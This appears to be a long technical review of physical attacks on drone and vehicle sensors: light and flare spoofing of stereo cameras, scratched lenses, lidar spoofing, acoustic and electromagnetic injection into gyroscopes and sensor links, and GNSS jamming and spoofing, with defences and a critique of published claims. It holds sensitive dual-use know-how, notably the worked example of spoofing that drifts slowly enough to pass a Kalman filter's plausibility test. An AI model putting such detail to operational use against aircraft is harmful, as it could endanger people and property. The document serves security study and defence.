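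A variant uses lens flare. Even in a lens with an anti-reflection coating, some of the light bounces between the glass surfaces and leaves a coloured blob elsewhere in the picture. Each of the two cameras produces its own blob, and the stereo matcher treats the two blobs as one object.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the matching software. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues fooled two classical matchers and three neural networks by adding bright patches to the images. They then gave each network two pictures from real attacks, one with paired lights and one with flare. False obstacles appeared in five of the six cases, and the exception was AANet, which seems to have smoothed the flare away. So this weakness doesn't come from training, unlike the weakness to printed patterns, and replacing a classical matcher with a learned one is not a defence.

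The hardware tests covered two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and one drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. That drone reacts to obstacles within 6 metres. The lights could create a false obstacle inside that limit from up to 13 metres away at night and 7 metres by day. The paper's headline figures of 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day include false readings too distant for the drone to react to.

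"Day" here meant 4,000 lux, roughly the light under an overcast sky. Full sunlight is more than ten times as bright. Zhou and colleagues warn that the attack can fail in stronger light because the cameras reduce their exposure and the real background stands out, so the range on a sunny day is probably shorter than 7 metres.

In free flight, the drone braked and hovered even though its pilot kept pushing the stick forward, because obstacle avoidance overrides the pilot. In a mode that follows a subject and steers around obstacles, the drone drifted off its path, and it shook when the researchers shifted the lights from side to side. The attack also worked in snow, rain and wind, though in those tests the drone flew at only 1 metre a second, 2 to 3 metres above the ground. The researchers used an unmodified commercial drone, but these flights were demonstrations without a measured success rate.

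Publicity for the work went beyond the results. MSUToday (2022), the news site of the researchers' university, reported successful attacks from "dozens of yards away", but the range was 15 metres, or about 16 yards. It also quoted the project's leader, Qiben Yan, on how an attacker might seize an Amazon parcel, although the team had pushed a real drone off course without bringing one to a chosen spot.

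DJI's spokesman called the method "clever but limited" in DroneDJ's *Can hackers seize control of your DJI drone with this trick?* and said it would take carefully calibrated lights, a nearby drone and a lot of luck. He was right that the drone must be nearby, but luck may matter less than he suggested, because the researchers found that rough aim was enough.

Of the drones in commercial use, those that inspect buildings fit these conditions best because they fly slowly and close to the structure. A parcel drone at cruising height is far out of range. Wing's delivery drone comes within the night-time range when it hovers to make a delivery, but the Phantom test doesn't show how its light-based distance sensors would respond.

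### Lens hoods and software changes

Yan told MSUToday that lens hoods and an update to the avoidance software would stop the attack. "We don't think it'll be very hard to do," he said of the software.

His own paper gives less reason for optimism about hoods. A hood blocks light from outside the camera's view, which would help in some cases. At night, for example, flare let the attack work from about 45 degrees to the side, although the drone's cameras see only 30 degrees to either side. But a hood cannot block a lamp that is in view, and it does nothing against the paired lights themselves. It also narrows the camera's view, which the drone needs to spot obstacles. Polarising filters, which cut glare from sunshine, failed against lights aimed straight at the lens.

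Another possible remedy is to cross-check the stereo images against a second source of distance measurements. The RealSense camera allowed a partial test of this, because it projects an infrared pattern and combines the distances it gets from that with its stereo images. The false obstacle remained with the pattern on, probably because the attacking light washed out the pattern. Other kinds of sensor may work better as a cross-check.

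Zhou and colleagues suggested that software could detect the attack by looking for overexposed pixels, but they did not test the idea, and low sun or a reflection off a window would presumably trigger false alarms. DJI said its research team had the findings and would keep them in mind, but it announced no fix. A published retest on an updated DJI drone is hard to find, so Yan's prediction about software remains untested on the aircraft he attacked.

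### Flicker that a camera records as stripes

DoubleStar requires someone to keep two lights pointed at a moving drone. Guo and Tan proposed avoiding this by placing a flickering surface, such as a lit panel, where the drone will see it.

Most drone stereo cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image one row at a time. A light that flickers quickly enough looks steady to people nearby but produces coloured stripes in the image, because the camera exposes some rows when the light is bright and others when it is dark.

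The stripes' effect on the measured distance depends on how well the two cameras are aligned and synchronised. If both are perfect, the two images show the same stripes. The network often places such a surface too far away, by tens of metres in places, probably because its training data contained no stripes. Guo and Tan call this a "hidden depth" attack. Real cameras are slightly misaligned, so the same flicker lands on different parts of the surface in each image. Once rectification has lined up the objects, the stripes no longer match, and parts of the surface seem closer than they are. In Guo and Tan's examples, the network placed a surface 7 metres away at about 2 metres, the shortest distance it can output. Poor synchronisation between the cameras has the same effect over the whole picture.

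The researchers did all of this in simulation. They added stripes to pictures from KITTI, a public collection of road scenes filmed from a car, and ran them through one network, PSMNet. They didn't fly a drone or test a physical stereo camera. The size of the errors doesn't carry over directly to most small drones, because their cameras are much closer together than KITTI's, which are 54 centimetres apart. By the formula above, a given pixel error changes the distance more when the cameras are closer together.

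The results also varied with what the attacker knew. Random flicker was enough to make the surface appear farther away, but with perfectly aligned cameras it almost never made the surface appear closer. To do that, the researchers needed to know the network's internals. With realistic misalignment, random flicker worked well near the left and right edges of the picture but less well in the middle, where a drone flying forward most needs accurate distance estimates. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would remove the stripes, so the choice of sensor may matter more for this attack than any change to the network.

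### Single cameras and scratched lenses

A single picture doesn't determine distance, so a model that estimates depth from one camera must rely on learned cues such as outlines, shading and the point where an object meets the ground. Stray light can disturb all of these cues.

In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) made small scratches on the cover in front of a camera. The picture looks normal until a compact bright light, such as a headlight or a glint of sun, hits the scratches and produces a streak. After a few minutes with the camera, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more.

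In tests of the scratch on recorded road scenes, the largest errors across three depth models placed vehicles 32% too close and 36% too far away. The smallest shift for any combination of model, lighting and direction was 5%. On vehicles and scenes not used to design the scratch, between 24% and 92% of the effect remained. The researchers then filmed an approaching car through scratched covers. In the strongest daytime case, the model estimated a distance of about 20 metres as 26. At night with the car's lights off, the average estimate changed by less than 2%.

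In another test, a commercial stereo camera with a scratch over only one lens measured a surface 21 metres away as 2 metres away, an error large enough to stop the Phantom drone.

The study also offers some evidence on whether software can deal with flare. Flare-removal software reduced the error but risked erasing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes made the error worse, and the attackers got around a retrained model by designing a new scratch for it. These tests did not include DoubleStar itself, but they suggest that "not very hard" is optimistic. He and colleagues recommend checking the optics instead. For a security drone left unattended in a rooftop dock, that could mean shining a lamp at each lens during maintenance, since a scratch would not show in an ordinary test picture.

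Apart from the stereo test, these results come from road scenes. Two other papers also report results from road scenes. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) placed extra lenses on a car's camera, and *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) put misleading objects in the scene.

### Lidar

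Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse. The distance is c × t / 2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. An echo from 20 metres takes about 133 nanoseconds. If the sensor accepts someone else's pulse after 33 nanoseconds, it records a point at 5 metres.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and look for a recognisable pattern in the echo. According to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, this stops attackers from making the sensor detect a false object of their choosing, an attack that works only on first-generation sensors. Attackers can still flood the sensor with pulses so that the real echoes are lost and a real object disappears. With stereo cameras, by contrast, the best-established result is a false obstacle.

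In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made objects vanish from a car's LiDAR data with a success rate of at least 96% as the car drove at 60 km/h to within its braking distance of 20 metres. Their system could attack from 110 metres. When they tried the removal attack on a vehicle running self-driving software, they limited the vehicle to 5 km/h on a private road at night.

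A defence inside the sensor looks promising but unfinished. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype lidar designed to send pulses in pairs, with a random gap and a random difference in strength, and to reject echoes that don't match both. Under attack, an unprotected sensor completely lost a pedestrian 40 metres away, while the matching rule preserved 73% of the measurements. The researchers ran the test indoors and applied the rule to recorded data afterwards, not on the chip in real time.

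*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to attack the lidar of a slow-moving vehicle in clear weather. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference, which needs less careful aim than a laser. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) targeted the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which many robots get by comparing successive lidar scans. Its proposed defence is to switch to inertial navigation when the scans look wrong, but on a small drone this works only for short periods.

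None of these experiments used a flying drone. A drone should be harder to hit with a laser than a car, because it tilts, climbs and turns, while a car on a road follows a predictable path at a fixed height. A drone hovering beside a building may be easier to hit. On survey flights, lidar is often used to map the site rather than to steer, so false or missing points might spoil the map without affecting the flight.

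### Stopping for nothing or hitting something

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) planted malicious software in the lidar of a military-style ground vehicle, then activated it with a light signal. The software created false obstacles that made the vehicle swerve and abandon its mission. When the software erased a real obstacle from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into it, even though its cameras were working normally.

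Zhou and colleagues stopped and diverted a real drone with false obstacles, but nobody in this literature has used light to make a drone hit something it should have detected. Geometry may explain the difference. With the example cameras above, an object 5 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels, and an error of 3 pixels is enough to make it appear beyond the Phantom's 6-metre limit. At 2 metres the disparity is 30 pixels, and the error has to exceed 20. To cause a collision, the error must therefore keep growing as the drone approaches. It must also cover enough of the surface that no near point remains to trigger braking, while a false obstacle needs only one small patch.

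Printed camouflage might meet those conditions better than light because it covers the object and stays there. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) blended an object into its background and caused a driving system to miss obstacles. *DepthVanish* (2025) disturbed a real Intel depth camera with printed patches. Neither study involved a drone, and the *DepthVanish* patches caused smaller errors in physical tests of stereo networks than in digital tests.

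A false obstacle can make a drone hover, which drains the battery, or swerve, which may send it into a real wall on a side where it has no cameras. Manufacturers could delay a drone's reaction to a doubtful obstacle, for example until it appears in several frames or a second sensor confirms it. The delay would make DoubleStar less effective, but it would also leave the drone less time to brake for a real crane cable or branch.

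## Sound and electromagnetic interference with motion sensors

Sound and radio energy can falsify a drone's measurements of its own motion, which a multicopter needs to stay level. Researchers have crashed drones with each, and in 2026 a team at the University of Michigan used sound to make a drone's camera switch from one person to another. In all the sound tests on drones described here, the source was on the aircraft or about 10 centimetres away.

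### A gyroscope on a chip

Small drones measure rotation with MEMS gyroscopes, chips with microscopic moving parts (MEMS stands for micro-electromechanical systems). Inside the chip, a tiny mass on springs vibrates constantly from side to side. When the chip rotates, the mass tends to keep going in its original direction, so relative to the chip it veers off at right angles. This is the Coriolis effect, and for a mass moving at speed v in a chip rotating at rate ω, the sideways acceleration is:

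a = 2 × ω × v

Electrodes detect the sideways movement, and the chip reports it as a rotation rate.

The springs give the mass a natural frequency. Sound is a pressure wave that shakes the chip. If its frequency is close to the natural one, each push arrives in step with the mass's movement and the pushes add up. At resonance, the mass moves 1/(2ζ) times as far as under a steady push of the same strength, where ζ (the damping ratio) measures how quickly the springs lose energy. If ζ is 0.001, it moves 500 times as far. The electrodes register this movement in the same way as movement caused by the Coriolis effect.

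Manufacturers usually set a gyroscope's resonant frequency above the range of human hearing, and some keep it secret. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, played tones at 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers. Seven resonated, some at audible frequencies. The other eight may still be vulnerable, because the datasheets for five of them list resonant frequencies that the tests failed to excite.

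### How a fast vibration looks like a slow rotation

The mass vibrates far faster than any drone turns, but software often can't discard the false reading as noise, because the chip records the movement only at intervals.

Suppose a gyroscope takes 100 readings a second and a sound makes its mass vibrate 1,001 times a second. (These are invented numbers.) Between two readings the mass completes 10.01 cycles, so each reading catches it one hundredth of a cycle further on than the last. After 100 readings, the recorded values trace out a single smooth cycle. The software receives what looks like a drone rocking gently to and fro once a second. Film makes wagon wheels seem to turn slowly for the same reason, and engineers call the effect aliasing. For a vibration of frequency F and a sampling rate S, the false frequency is:

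false frequency = F − n × S

Here n is the whole number that brings n × S closest to F, which is 10 in the example.

If F were an exact multiple of S, the reading would be constant and the drone would seem to turn steadily in one direction. This would suit an attacker, but it is hard to maintain. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) showed that any drift in the sampling rate changes the false frequency n times as much. In the example, a drift of 0.05 readings a second changes the false frequency by 0.5 cycles a second. Sampling clocks drift as the chip warms up, and n is often larger than 10.

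### From the false reading to a crash

The flight controller subtracts the measured rotation from the commanded rotation and uses the error, e, to correct the rotor speeds:

correction = K₁ × e + K₂ × (accumulated e) + K₃ × (change in e)

The three constants set how strongly the drone reacts. If the measured rotation suddenly swings back and forth, the first and third terms become very large and outweigh the pilot's commands. The rotors then tilt the drone, and the gyroscope adds this real movement to the false one.

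Son and colleagues analysed the flight software of two home-built drones and found that it did not check the gyroscope's readings before using them. They fixed a small speaker to each drone, 10 centimetres above the gyroscope. On the first drone, the sound made the rotor commands swing between their upper and lower limits, and the drone crashed in all 20 trials. In a simulation, false readings 37% as large as those in the flights were enough to move every rotor command across its full range.

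The second drone kept flying normally because the sound disturbed only its measurement of rotation about the vertical axis, and it also had a magnetometer, an electronic compass, to measure its heading. Whether a drone crashes therefore depends on which gyroscope it carries and which other sensors measure the same motion.

### Pushing the reading in one direction

A false reading that swings equally in both directions adds up to no net rotation, so it can shake a machine but not steer it. Tu and colleagues found two ways to produce a net rotation. One strengthens the sound while the false rotation points the desired way and weakens it during the rest of the cycle. The other flips the false signal whenever it is about to change direction, so that both halves of the cycle add rotation in the desired direction. The average false rotation is at most 1/π of the peak (32%) with the first method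 and 2/π (64%) with the second. In tests on two motionless phones, the averages were 15% and 58% of the peak. One phone registered almost three full turns in 25 seconds.

Researchers played sound at 25 devices, including scooters, phones, virtual-reality headsets and camera stabilisers. The sound affected 23 of them, and the researchers could steer 17. None of the devices was a drone, and the most similar were two handheld camera stabilisers, both of which the researchers could turn. The stabilisers also sense gravity, and this gradually corrected the false tilt and limited how far the camera moved. Gravity gives no information about heading, so it cannot correct a false turn to the left or right.

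### From a drifting camera to the wrong person

The camera on a drone's gimbal has its own gyroscope. When this gyroscope registers a turn to the left, the gimbal's motors turn the camera to the right to keep the picture steady. If the reading is false, the motors move a camera that was already steady, and the view drifts, though the aircraft may fly normally.

A small turn of the camera can confuse an object tracker. Turning the camera by an angle θ (in radians) shifts the centre of the picture by about f × θ pixels, where f is the focal length, as before. If f is 1,000 and two people stand 1.5 metres apart, 10 metres from the drone, they are 150 pixels apart in the picture. A turn of about 9 degrees then puts the second person where the first one was.

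Li and colleagues' 2026 attack, Banshee, exploits this weakness. Some trackers predict the target's next position from its past motion and choose the detected person who fits best. Others, like the trackers in the umbrella tests, match appearance near the last box and give lower scores to candidates far from its centre. A sudden camera movement can make either kind switch to a second person, whom the drone then follows at its usual distance. If the movement doesn't place the second person where the tracker is looking for the target, the tracker may stop tracking anyone.

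Before the attack, the attacker measures how an identical gimbal responds to sound. During the attack, they must know where the drone and both people are and which way the camera points, and they run a substitute tracker to predict what the drone's tracker will do. A program uses this information to choose the next camera movement four times a second. The second person, who may be an accomplice, has to stay within a few metres of the first and in the right direction, because each gimbal is easiest to disturb about one axis.

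### What the Banshee percentages mean

The published success rates in simulation conflict. *Target Switch Attacks on Gimbal-Stabilized Visual Tracking Systems via Acoustic Injection*, a conference poster by Li, Brewington and colleagues from April 2026, gives 98.3% in the abstract and 96.1% in the main text. The full paper gives 93.6%, which combines the 75.0% of cases in which the tracker switched to the other person or vehicle and the 18.6% in which it lost both. The paper doesn't explain the change, but its figure is the one to use because it comes with results for each tracker and the project's website repeats it. The physical result, 95.5%, is the same in all three places.

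| Test | Trials | Switched target | Switched or lost target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five trackers and two gimbals | 108 per combination | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| Bench, transducer fixed to the gimbal | 50 | 78% | 98% |
| Bench, loudspeaker about 10 cm away | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| Hovering drone, transducer fixed to the gimbal | 10 | 60% | 80% |

The 95.5% combines the last three rows, which total 105 successes in 110 trials. Of those trials, 100 took place on a bench. The trials that used a transducer, a small device that turns an electrical signal into vibration, don't count as remote because fixing one to a gimbal means handling the drone. The loudspeaker trials worked without contact, with the drone standing on a platform and the loudspeaker directly below the gimbal. Li and colleagues conclude from these trials that an attacker doesn't need physical access, but none of the 110 trials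 combined a loudspeaker with a flying drone.

The ten flights are still valuable because they tested a commercial drone's built-in tracker without knowledge of its software. While the drone hovered at about 5 metres, its tracker switched to the other person six times and lost its target twice. Like the umbrella tests, ten flights give only a rough idea of the true rate.

The simulation is weaker evidence for a remote attack than its size suggests. It models the gimbals using tests with an attached transducer, so it assumes vibration as strong as the transducer produced. For the cheaper of the two gimbals, the researchers measured which vibrations moved it but adjusted the strength of those vibrations in the simulation.

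The paper also calls switching without an attack negligible, which isn't quite right for SORT, a simple motion-based tracker. SORT switched targets in 11.1% of trials with no attack and lost its target in another 13%. In simulated gusts, it lost its target in 75% of trials. Its 94% failure rate under attack on the more expensive gimbal is therefore less impressive than it looks, although the wind never made it switch targets.

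More advanced trackers did no better. DaSiamRPN, which is designed to ignore similar-looking objects, switched in 92.6% of trials on one gimbal and 97.2% on the other, the highest rates of the five. Li and colleagues suggest that it recognises people well enough to lock onto the wrong one instead of losing both. Switching was less likely when the drone flew at 20 metres instead of 10, which made people smaller and led to more lost targets. It was also less likely when the camera recorded 60 frames a second instead of 30, which halves the shift between frames.

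The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but noted that the flights covered few scenarios, all with the vibration source close by. They also questioned whether other gimbals have an axis so easy to disturb.

### Radio energy in the sensor link

An attacker can also corrupt the readings after they leave the sensor. The IMU sends them to the flight controller as bits. In one common arrangement, a voltage below 0.9 volts on the data line counts as a 0 and a voltage above 2.3 volts counts as a 1, while a second line carries a clock signal that sets when to read each bit. A strong radio wave adds voltage to both lines, which can flip bits or shift when they are read, so that the controller receives meaningless data.

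Circuits can act as antennas by accident, and researchers had already used this weakness against medical devices, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to drones in *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels* (EMI stands for electromagnetic interference). They wrapped parts of a test circuit in foil to find where the energy got in. Covering the sensor and wires made no difference, but covering part of the control board stopped the interference, so the board was the antenna. Each board model was most sensitive at its own frequency, whichever sensor they connected.

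Electromagnetic interference with the link that carries sensor readings has an advantage over sound for the attacker, because it corrupts the readings from every sensor on that link at once. The magnetometer that saved one of the drones in the 2015 tests wouldn't help if its readings travelled over the same link.

In a shielded chamber, researchers used electromagnetic interference to crash hovering drones almost instantly from several metres away. Those drones probably had hobby-grade electronics. A separate note, *Restrictions on EMI attacks on commercial drones*, explains why the researchers could not run the same test on a DJI drone or one with a Pixhawk controller, which is common in professional aircraft. The Pixhawk drone could not hover without satellite signals, which the chamber blocked, and the DJI drone needed more room than the chamber safely allowed.

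Jang and colleagues tested both control boards on a bench from 10 centimetres away. The interference broke the Pixhawk's sensor link. On the DJI board, it produced the same voltage that had corrupted the Pixhawk's readings, but the team couldn't observe the DJI board's readings. Commercial boards needed 100 to 200 times as much power as hobby boards, though the distances may have differed. The team attributes the gap to interference standards that commercial products must meet and hobby boards don't have to. The published crashes therefore show that the method works on flying drones, but not that it works on a typical commercial one.

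### Could someone do this from the ground?

Distance is the biggest obstacle to attacks that use sound. Sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, and Li and colleagues found that the gimbal's movement is proportional to the strength of the signal. A loudspeaker that turns a camera at 100 degrees a second from 10 centimetres would therefore turn it at only 2 degrees a second from 5 metres. At 30 frames a second, the example camera's picture would shift by about one pixel a frame, which a tracker should easily tolerate. Restoring the original effect would take 2,500 times the acoustic power, or a beam that concentrates the sound.

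Son and colleagues calculated that their small speaker would work from about 17 centimetres and a powerful long-range loudspeaker from about 38 metres. They didn't test either distance, and their formula leaves out the air's absorption of high-pitched sound. Tu and colleagues measured their ranges indoors, on mostly stationary devices. They detected some effect from as far as 7.8 metres on the most sensitive device, but from only 1.2 and 1.8 metres on the two camera stabilisers. Steering worked at roughly a third to a half of those distances.

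Li and colleagues suggest that ultrasonic emitters or lasers could extend the range beyond 100 metres. The laser idea comes from Shamsi, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), who used laser pulses to create sound near a gyroscope in *Threat Modeling Laser-Induced Acoustic Interference in Computer Vision-Assisted Vehicles*. The pulses raised the noise in the gyroscope's readings 300-fold, but this was an early laboratory experiment, far short of an attack on a distant drone outdoors.

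Rotor noise probably offers limited protection, because a sensor's resonating mass responds mainly to sound near its own frequency, and noise at other frequencies doesn't cancel that response. The rotors were running in Son's 20 crashes and in Banshee's ten flights, but in both cases the sound source was on the aircraft. Nobody seems to have tested whether a sound beam from the ground would get through the turbulent air around the rotors.

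A drone's movement is a serious problem for an attacker trying to control the sensor's reading. The attacker has to keep the beam on the drone and tune the sound, which took Tu and colleagues 10 to 60 seconds by hand even for stationary devices. The drone's speed also changes the pitch of the sound that reaches it. If the drone in the earlier example approaches the loudspeaker at 1 metre a second, the 1,001 vibrations a second become about 1,004, and the false rocking quickens from one cycle a second to four. The shift is larger at ultrasonic frequencies. A transducer on the gimbal avoids this problem because it moves with the drone. Crashing a drone requires less precision, because the sound only has to stay near resonance.

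Owning an identical drone is the easiest condition to meet, at least for models on general sale. Son and colleagues tested 12 chips of one gyroscope model, and all 12 resonated within the same narrow frequency range, although the strength of the response varied. An attacker may therefore learn enough about other drones of the same model by buying one, unless the manufacturer changes the sensor between batches.

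Radio interference avoids some of these problems because rotor noise doesn't affect it, the drone's speed barely changes its frequency, and it only has to corrupt the data, so it doesn't need constant adjustment. But the power it requires also grows with the square of the distance. With the same antenna, an attack that works from 10 centimetres needs roughly 10,000 times as much power from 10 metres, though a directional antenna would reduce this. The researchers had to work in a shielded chamber because radio regulations prohibit such strong signals in the open.

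For now, tampering with a drone looks like a more realistic way to use sound than a loudspeaker on the ground. Li and colleagues imagine someone posing as a maintenance technician and attaching a device during servicing. Son and colleagues note that police and rescue drones may already carry loudspeakers for talking to people, which an attacker could use as the sound source. The attacker would have to break into the drone's software, but would avoid the problems of distance and aim.

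### Shielding, filters and better converters

The simplest remedy is to surround the gyroscope with sound-absorbing material. Son and colleagues tried paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam, which performed about equally well and left about 24%, 16% and 60% of the original effect on the three axes. Tu and colleagues cite tests in which 12 millimetres of metallic fibre cloth cut the false signal by 65% and sometimes by 90%. A layer that thick is bulky for a chip a few millimetres across. It adds weight, which matters particularly on a gimbal, and can trap heat or interfere with neighbouring sensors. A louder source can also overcome the shielding.

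An electronic filter can remove the fast vibration, but only if it acts before the chip samples the signal. Afterwards, the false rotation is as slow as a real one, and a digital filter lets both through. A simple analogue filter with cut-off frequency c passes this fraction of a vibration at frequency F:

fraction = 1 / √(1 + (F/c)²)

A low-pass filter with a cut-off at 50 cycles a second lets through only about 5% of the 1,001-cycle vibration, but it also delays genuine readings by about 3 milliseconds, which is a drawback in a gimbal that has to react quickly. Many gyroscopes already have such a filter and are still vulnerable, and Tu and colleagues suspect that manufacturers set the cut-off too high.

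The converter that samples the signal could also take readings at slightly random intervals, so that the vibration would produce scattered noise instead of a smooth false rotation. Or it could average two readings taken half a vibration cycle apart, so that the vibration's effects would cancel out. Both methods make measurements of real motion a little less accurate, and small errors add up over a long flight. Tu and colleagues propose varying the sampling rate instead, which they expect to preserve accuracy, but they didn't test it.

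Filters and converters are part of the sensor, so changing them can protect future drones but not those already in use. Earlier defences could not get a drone under attack to its destination, so Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Un-Rocking Drones*, tried to recover the true readings from the corrupted ones without new hardware. Li and colleagues doubt that this would help a gimbal, because learned filters need large models that run too slowly to stabilise a camera.

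Recovering the original data is even less promising against radio interference, which can destroy them before they reach the controller. The foil test suggests that a metal cover over the control board could help, but it would add weight and trap heat, and the drone's antennas would have to stay outside it.

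## False radio signals about position and nearby aircraft

A drone's satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver calculates its position from outside radio signals. If it locks onto convincing imitations, it works normally but reports the wrong position. Attacks that use sound or electromagnetic interference, by contrast, have to disturb a sensor or its wiring. Aircraft also broadcast their own positions by radio, and an attacker can fake those broadcasts too.

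### Why a receiver accepts a false satellite

Each navigation satellite transmits a known code, along with data about its orbit and the time. The receiver measures how long the code took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. It needs four distances because it has four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. If the receiver locks onto a copy of one satellite's code that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the real one, that satellite seems about 30 metres further away, and the calculated position shifts.

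Nothing in the civilian GPS signal proves that it came from a satellite. Its codes and format are public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, which also lets anyone generate an imitation. The real signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive fainter than the receiver's background noise, so the receiver can detect them only by searching for the known codes. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the engineering institute IEEE, traces the vulnerability to this open design and low power, and adds that a small drone can spare little weight or computing power for defences.

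Jamming blocks out the real signals with noise. The drone's calculated position becomes erratic and then disappears, so the autopilot can at least detect the loss. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones, which can produce a position that is steady and precise but wrong.

### Interference that has already reached civilian drones

tv3.lt's *Rusai ruošiasi „Zapad“ ir blokuoja GPS* reported in 2025 that jamming from Russia's Kaliningrad region had caused civilian owners to lose dozens of drones along the Lithuanian coast. One was a university's €10,000 aircraft, which crashed into the dunes. Lifeguards in the resort of Palanga had saved 15 people with the help of a drone the previous summer, but they stopped flying it because it might fall on someone.

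An experienced pilot told the broadcaster that a drone that loses GPS drifts with the wind rather than dropping immediately, and that a skilled person can still land it. This is less reassuring for a parcel drone, which no one is steering by hand.

A scientist in the same report recommended RTK (real-time kinematic positioning), which uses corrections from a ground station to reach centimetre accuracy, and said it would leave practically no way to mislead a drone about its location. This seems too optimistic, because RTK still depends on satellite signals. Zeng and colleagues explain that jamming can stop the ground station from producing corrections, and that spoofing corrupts the measurements RTK uses.

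Spoofing is the likelier explanation for why three online news outlets lost control of drones at an anti-government protest in Tbilisi on 4 October 2025. *დაბრმავებული” დრონები და აეროპორტში “გადატანილი” თავისუფლების მოედანი*, a report by Radio Tavisupleba, Radio Free Europe's Georgian service, describes one drone that fell onto a roof in the city centre while its navigation system placed it near the airport. Another drone's flight log showed it heading for the airport, 18 kilometres away, but its owner searched there and found nothing. That owner could still turn the camera after losing control of the flight path, which suggests the control link was working. Late that evening, phones in the city centre also showed locations near the airport.

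Many consumer drones have software that stops them from flying near airports, which may explain the choice of false location. The journalists suspected state agencies, but the report doesn't prove who was responsible. Radio Tavisupleba's own drone was flying low, and its operator managed to bring it back.

Much interference with satellite navigation is accidental. GPS World's *GPS jamming at UAV expo* cites a European project that detected more than 450,000 signals capable of causing it, only about 10% of them intentional. Accidental interference has crashed survey drones, so a drone that loses its position over a building site has not necessarily been attacked.

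### One cycle of a Kalman filter

The state estimator described earlier is usually a Kalman filter. In the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, the filter predicts more often than it corrects because the IMU produces readings faster than GNSS does, according to Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) in *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*.

Consider a drone hovering over a building site, and only its east–west position. The numbers here are invented and leave out random noise. The filter first predicts that the drone is still at 0 metres, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 1.5 metres. A GNSS fix then arrives with an uncertainty of 2 metres. The gap between the fix and the prediction is the innovation, r. Its expected variance, S, is the sum of the two variances:

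S = 1.5² + 2² = 6.25

When the signal is genuine, the gap between the prediction and the fix is therefore typically about 2.5 metres. The gain from the earlier formula is the prediction's share of the gap's variance, 2.25 / 6.25 = 0.36, so the filter moves its estimate 36% of the way towards the fix.

Before making the correction, the filter can test whether the gap is plausible. The standard test divides the squared gap by its expected variance and rejects the fix if the result is too large:

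r² / S > 6.63

The test value for a genuine fix stays below 6.63 in 99% of cases, which here means a gap of up to 6.4 metres. When a measurement has several components, r becomes a vector and S a matrix, and the test becomes rᵀS⁻¹r > χ²(α, d). The threshold χ²(α, d) comes from the chi-square distribution for d components at confidence level α. *A Security-Aware Edge Artificial Intelligence Framework for Robust Autonomous Decision-Making* (Silva, 2026) uses this test at the 99% level.

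If a false signal suddenly moves the fix 30 metres east, the result is 900 / 6.25 = 144, and the filter rejects the fix.

If the false position instead moves east by half a metre a second, with one fix a second, the gap stops growing at about 1.4 metres. At that size, each correction is 36% of the gap, or half a metre, which matches the drift added since the last fix. The test then gives 0.3, far below the threshold. After a minute, the false position has moved the same 30 metres as before, but the filter has followed it, and the controller has flown the real drone about 29 metres west to keep the estimate at 0.

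A camera can expose this if it provides an independent position, for example by matching the ground below to a stored map. Suppose the camera's estimate has an uncertainty of 3 metres and places the drone 29 metres west, while the filter places it at 0. The same test applied to this gap gives about 81. The result would have crossed the threshold after about 19 seconds, when the drone was between 8 and 9 metres off course. The check fails if the software keeps resetting the camera's estimate to the GNSS position, because the estimate then drifts along with the false signal.

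The test is also weaker after a gap in reception, because the filter's uncertainty grows while it relies on the IMU alone. If the prediction's uncertainty has reached 15 metres when a false fix arrives 30 metres from the predicted position, S is 229, the test gives 3.9, and the filter accepts the jump that it rejected before.

With a 99% threshold, 1% of genuine fixes also fail, so autopilots don't normally react to a single failure. According to Erba and colleagues, ArduPilot's failsafe triggers when the gap stays above its threshold for more than a second, and the drone then lands. This limits how far a false position can take the aircraft, but an attacker who only wants to end a flight may not need to get a false position past the filter.

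### Ending a flight is easier than steering one

To steer a drone with false signals, an attacker has to watch how it reacts to each false position and adjust the next one to match. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, tested this on popular commercial drones from DJI and Autel, using a system that let a person change the false signals in real time. The drones were vulnerable, but full control required careful manipulation of the signals throughout the flight. The tests took place in a controlled chamber. Outdoors, an attacker would also have to deal with wind, distance and signals from the real satellites.

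*Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) describes a simpler attack, in which researchers transmitted false signals near a DJI Mavic 2 Pro after it and its controller had locked onto the real ones. The controller accepted the false location, but the drone did not. The researchers assume DJI had added a countermeasure but could not find out what it was. A more gradual attack might have succeeded.

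False GPS signals can steer a drone in the field, at least under test conditions. *On GPS spoofing of aerial platforms* describes a June 2012 demonstration in which a University of Texas team spoofed a small drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The aircraft was a Hornet Mini that used a Kalman filter, according to GPS World, so a filter alone didn't prevent the attack.

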